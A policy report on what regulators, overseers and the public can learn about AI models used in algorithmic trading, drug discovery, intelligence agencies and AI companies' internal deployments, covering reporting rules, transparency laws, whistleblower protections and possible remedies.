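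The firm identifies each algorithm by a code. *RTS 22* (2016), the technical standard behind the rule, requires these codes to be unique and consistent. If a firm calls one of its algorithms A17, the regulator can search the firm's reports, which the public never sees, for every trade A17 made and check for signs of manipulation. But the code doesn't show whether A17 is a neural network or ten fixed rules, what data it uses or how it will behave.

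A revised Article 26 will apply once the EU updates the technical standard. Until then, the older version remains in force, and it also requires firms to identify the algorithm. In July 2026, ESMA (2026) proposed a "Report Once" system to remove duplication between the EU's reporting rules, so the format may change again.

Britain kept the requirement when it left the EU but is simplifying its reports. The Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts them from 65 fields to 52, starting in April 2028. It also drops currency derivatives because the regulator gets similar data under another rule, although it doesn't get that data from the British branches of foreign firms. Ordinary currency trades, a large part of XTX's business, were never covered.

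Supervisors can also question firms directly. A February briefing by ESMA (2026) for national supervisors of algorithmic trading deals briefly with AI. According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested one. For example, if a model's typical order grows by 1% every trading day and the firm tests only daily changes of more than 5%, orders will be 82% larger after 60 trading days without the firm having tested the change.

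### What American funds and trading firms report

Investment advisers who run hedge funds and other private funds in the United States report on them through Form PF. They file it confidentially with the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The public sees only aggregate statistics. Proprietary trading firms normally have no private funds to report on, so the form does not cover them.

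Form PF may soon cover fewer advisers. In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026), the SEC estimates that about half of the advisers would no longer have to file, while the form would still cover more than 90% of the assets. The threshold for large hedge fund advisers would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for the 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026) reports that the agencies were still considering comments in September and had postponed an earlier set of changes to the form until July 2027.

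An asset threshold makes sense for spotting funds that could endanger the financial system, but it is a poor way to find unusual AI. American hedge funds that described themselves as AI-driven together held about $12 billion in 2024, so at most 12 advisers could have reached the proposed threshold through such funds alone.

Form 13F, by contrast, covers proprietary trading firms. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) explains that anyone who controls at least $100 million of the securities on the SEC's 13F list must file, including firms that make markets or trade only for themselves. The filings are public and due 45 days after the end of each quarter, so a purchase in early January may not appear until mid-May.

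The filings can be misleading about market makers because they leave out short positions. If a firm owns $500 million of a company's shares and has sold $490 million of the same shares short, its filing shows a $500 million stake, although the firm would gain or lose as if it owned only $10 million. At a firm's request, the SEC can also keep a position confidential for up to a year at a time, for example while the firm is still buying. Firms don't have to state on the form whether a person or a model chose the shares.

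### What financial regulators know about AI

Financial regulators have begun to ask about AI separately. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but can't give them orders, describes their progress in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The FSB received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

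Most of these authorities collect some data on AI use, usually through voluntary surveys. Just over half of those that collect it publish combined results. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none does so more often. The surveys may miss the firms that matter most. The FSB warns that voluntary surveys can give a biased sample and that firms whose business depends on AI may be less willing to describe it publicly.

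Only a few authorities track whether AI is making firms trade alike, and inconsistent definitions make this harder to do. Some firms that adapt a model bought from a supplier report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. If two banks adapt the same model and classify it differently, a regulator who counts suppliers will miss that the banks share a weakness.

The authorities the FSB interviewed prefer rules that treat all technology alike. This is reasonable for many purposes, since a $1 billion loss does a bank the same harm whether a model or a trader caused it. It works less well for models that several firms share, because the regulator has to know which model each firm uses. Most respondents plan to collect more information, and algorithmic trading is one of their priorities. Some suggested regularly asking a few simple questions, which would probably be more useful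 than a long survey that few firms answer.

### Drug regulators and the discovery stage

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports a significant increase in submissions that use AI, at stages from animal tests to manufacturing. In January 2025 the agency published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, draft guidance on how companies should justify work done with AI.

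Under the draft, a company first defines the question a model helps to answer and the model's role. It then judges the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is reliable. If it relies on a model alone to decide which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a dangerous side effect, it needs much more evidence than if doctors also monitor every patient.

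The FDA's draft guidance does not cover drug discovery, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. RAPS later reported that an FDA official, Fakhouri, cited predicting how a protein folds as an example of what the draft excludes. The agency wants to know when AI produces a measurement used to judge whether a drug works. The guidance would not cover Insilico's use of AI to choose rentosertib's target and design the molecule, but it would apply if the company had used AI to measure scarring in patients' lungs.

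A 2023 FDA discussion paper did cover drug discovery and drew more than 800 comments, so the agency evidently considered the subject before leaving it out of its guidance. Drug Discovery News still listed the guidance as a draft in 2026. Neither the draft nor the principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued together in January 2026 are binding.

The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI covers drug discovery but treats it as mostly low-risk, because a poorly performing model mainly hurts the company using it. Stricter standards apply if the company later uses the results as evidence for approval.

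That reasoning leaves out the good molecules that a model wrongly rejects, and patients lose a possible treatment as a result. But a drug regulator can hardly judge a medicine that no one submits, and it cannot make a company pursue one. Patents do not fill this gap either, because applicants rarely have to mention AI.

### Exclusions for national security

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. If police later use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and intelligence agencies has duties under the Act because of its civilian business, but the Act does not require the agencies to report how they use the model.

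In the United States, most federal agencies, including the Department of Agriculture, have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The White House budget office kept this requirement in April 2025. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses, and the policy also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so a successor to SKYNET would not be listed.

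President Biden set separate rules for AI in national security in an October 2024 memorandum. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required agencies to test high-impact systems and keep inventories of them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of policies made under Biden's main AI order, including the memorandum. A president can replace such a memorandum without Congress and classify the new one, so these rules give outsiders little lasting assurance.

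Overseers with security clearance can learn much more. US law requires the government to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Each committee has a few dozen staff to help it oversee 18 agencies and organisations. Committee members normally can't tell the public about classified programmes.

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew through the committee's access that the NSA was collecting phone records, but he could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden broke the law by disclosing the program.

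The government can also weaken an overseer. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reviews American counterterrorism programmes and publishes much of what it finds. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving only one. The board needs a quorum of three to start new work.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a team of serving and former senior judges approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants and inspect the agencies, which must give them the information they need. The commissioner publishes an annual report, though the prime minister can keep parts of it secret. A warrant covers what an agency may collect and examine, so an agency can probably change the model that ranks the material without a new warrant, and inspectors would have to ask to find out about the change.

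Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members and relies on staff from the Cabinet Office, a department of the government it oversees. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, complained publicly that the committee lacked resources and independence. A committee with few technical staff will struggle to check what GCHQ tells it about a model's accuracy.

### AI companies and their internal models

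AI companies have recently come under laws that explicitly mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares two state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on large developers of frontier models. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act.

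| Rule | Status | What officials learn about internal use | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risks every quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model it releases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | The same, plus a register of developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Much the same |
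| EU AI Act and code | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Mainly the safety framework, with a detailed report once a model is on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries in some cases |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask | None identified | Little directly, though Congress would get a yearly plan |

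Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these rules. The first is that companies can dispute whether a system is covered. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Except in clear cases, such as a model that writes most of the company's code or one that three researchers try for an afternoon, the company largely decides for itself whether its use is extensive.

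The EU AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to develop its next commercial model shouldn't qualify for this exemption, because that work is product research. Drug companies could face a similar argument over their discovery models.

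The federal bill would ban a company from deploying an advanced system unless it met its other duties under the bill, but "deploy" means giving someone outside the company access. A company that kept the system to itself could ignore those duties without triggering the ban.

The second gap is that internal models change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more of its own software. By March the model may be able to do far more, but the company need not separately report any step it considers minor. The next quarterly summary may mention the result. The EU code requires a new assessment after a material change, but here too the company decides what is material. European supervisors of trading algorithms worry about the same build-up of small changes.

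The third gap is that officials can demand detailed information from a company only if they already know it has a system worth asking about, which is often what they are trying to find out when the system is internal. New York's register will identify the developers but not their internal models. Even where companies must report, the state laws require only summaries and give officials no independent way to check them. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that what a company withholds can change how its safeguards look.

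None of these laws was meant for the specialised models in trading or drug discovery. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. XTX's 25,000 chips would together need about 116 days to reach that threshold if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Even then, SB 53 would not cover a model that only forecasts prices, because it isn't general-purpose.

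### Protection for whistleblowers

When officials don't know that a system exists, an employee may be the only person who can tell them. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no such protection. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

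SB 53 protects whistleblowers only when they report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law to the authorities or inside the company, not when they leak to the press. If an engineer discovers that an AI company is secretly trading with its best model, and the trading is legal and endangers nobody's life, SB 53 gives the engineer no protection for reporting it.

In finance, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. This is a strong incentive to report fraud, but keeping a trading model secret isn't fraud, so there is normally nothing to report.

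American intelligence staff can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, by a set procedure, to the congressional committees, but they are not protected if they give classified information to a journalist. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence either. The people who revealed SKYNET and Lavender took legal risks that an employee reporting to a California regulator would not face.

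### Possible remedies

Companies could report more to regulators confidentially. California already requires this for internal models, so other governments could copy it fairly easily. But a regulator who sees only a summary has to trust the company that wrote it. Kwon and Casper suggest also requiring companies to submit the underlying test data and methods. They point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

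Even occasional checks would help catch false reports. If inspectors thoroughly checked a random tenth of all quarterly reports, a company that falsified every report would have a 72% chance of being caught within three years (1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72). Banks and drug companies already give their regulators very sensitive data, though companies could reasonably worry about leaks.

**Delayed publication.** The 13F filing shows that a delay can protect a firm's plans while still giving the public some information. The right delay depends on how fast the secret loses value. Publishing a trading signal after three years gives away a quarter of its original value if that value halves every 18 months, but about 65% if it halves every 58 months.

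A serious weakness of delayed publication is that a model harming people now may do all its damage before the publication date. To prevent an immediate catastrophe, somebody needs access at once. Delayed publication would still let researchers find mistakes that are likely to recur, and a company that knows its records will come out has a reason to be careful. It would be especially useful in drug research, where old data on rejected molecules could help others long after the owner has lost interest.

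An independent auditor can examine the system itself and publish a conclusion without revealing the methods. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may not look very hard. A tiny firm with one active accountant approved Madoff's accounts for years. METR has been far more critical of Anthropic than that firm was of Madoff, but Anthropic had a veto over the publication of at least one METR review.

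A law could deal with much of this by letting the regulator choose the auditor, guaranteeing access and forbidding the company to block the findings. Hiring enough qualified auditors would be harder, because AI companies and trading firms want the same experts. Auditors of intelligence agencies would also need security clearance and a way to report to someone outside the agency.

People would learn from a public register that a system exists, which they may not learn from the other remedies. An intelligence agency would object that any entry detailed enough to be useful would also help its targets. That is a good argument against listing the signals a model looks for, but a much weaker one against an entry such as "software that ranks intercepted calls for review", from which adversaries would learn nothing new. The EU's planned register of high-risk AI systems includes a compromise of this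 kind. Police and border agencies would register their systems in a closed section that only certain authorities can read.

Trading firms and drug companies could also register their important models without revealing much. But a register of thousands of routine models might get as little attention as the public records that people already ignore. The register would be more useful if regulators used it to find models that many firms share.

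All four remedies need a definition of which systems they cover. Kwon and Casper compare two approaches. A law could define systems by what they do, such as working with sensitive infrastructure, but companies would have to classify their own systems and officials could not easily check the results. It could instead set a numerical threshold, such as the total compute a model has used while running, which is easier to verify but may include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. A compute threshold would work badly in markets and intelligence, where a model that uses little compute can have large effects. The number of decisions a system makes and the stakes of those decisions would be better criteria there, even if they are harder to measure.

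Penalties also have to be severe enough to deter companies. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that grow with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, or a ban on releasing new models until the company complies. Any of these would be a stronger deterrent, but only if somebody discovers the violation.

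### Who sees what

| Field | What the regulator or overseer sees | What the public sees | What nobody outside normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | In the EU and Britain, most trades and a code for the algorithm behind each; in the US, confidential reports on larger private funds | Prices, quarterly lists of US-listed shares, some survey results | How the models work, what they learned from and how much they moved a price |
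| Drug discovery | Full test results once a company seeks permission for human trials, and AI that supports the evidence for approval | Patents, trial registers and reviews of approved drugs | Why a model ranked a target or molecule as it did, and most of what it rejected |
| Intelligence | Classified programmes that agencies disclose or inspectors ask about | Broad policies, censored reports and leaks | Mistakes the agency never noticed, and models that no overseer asked about |
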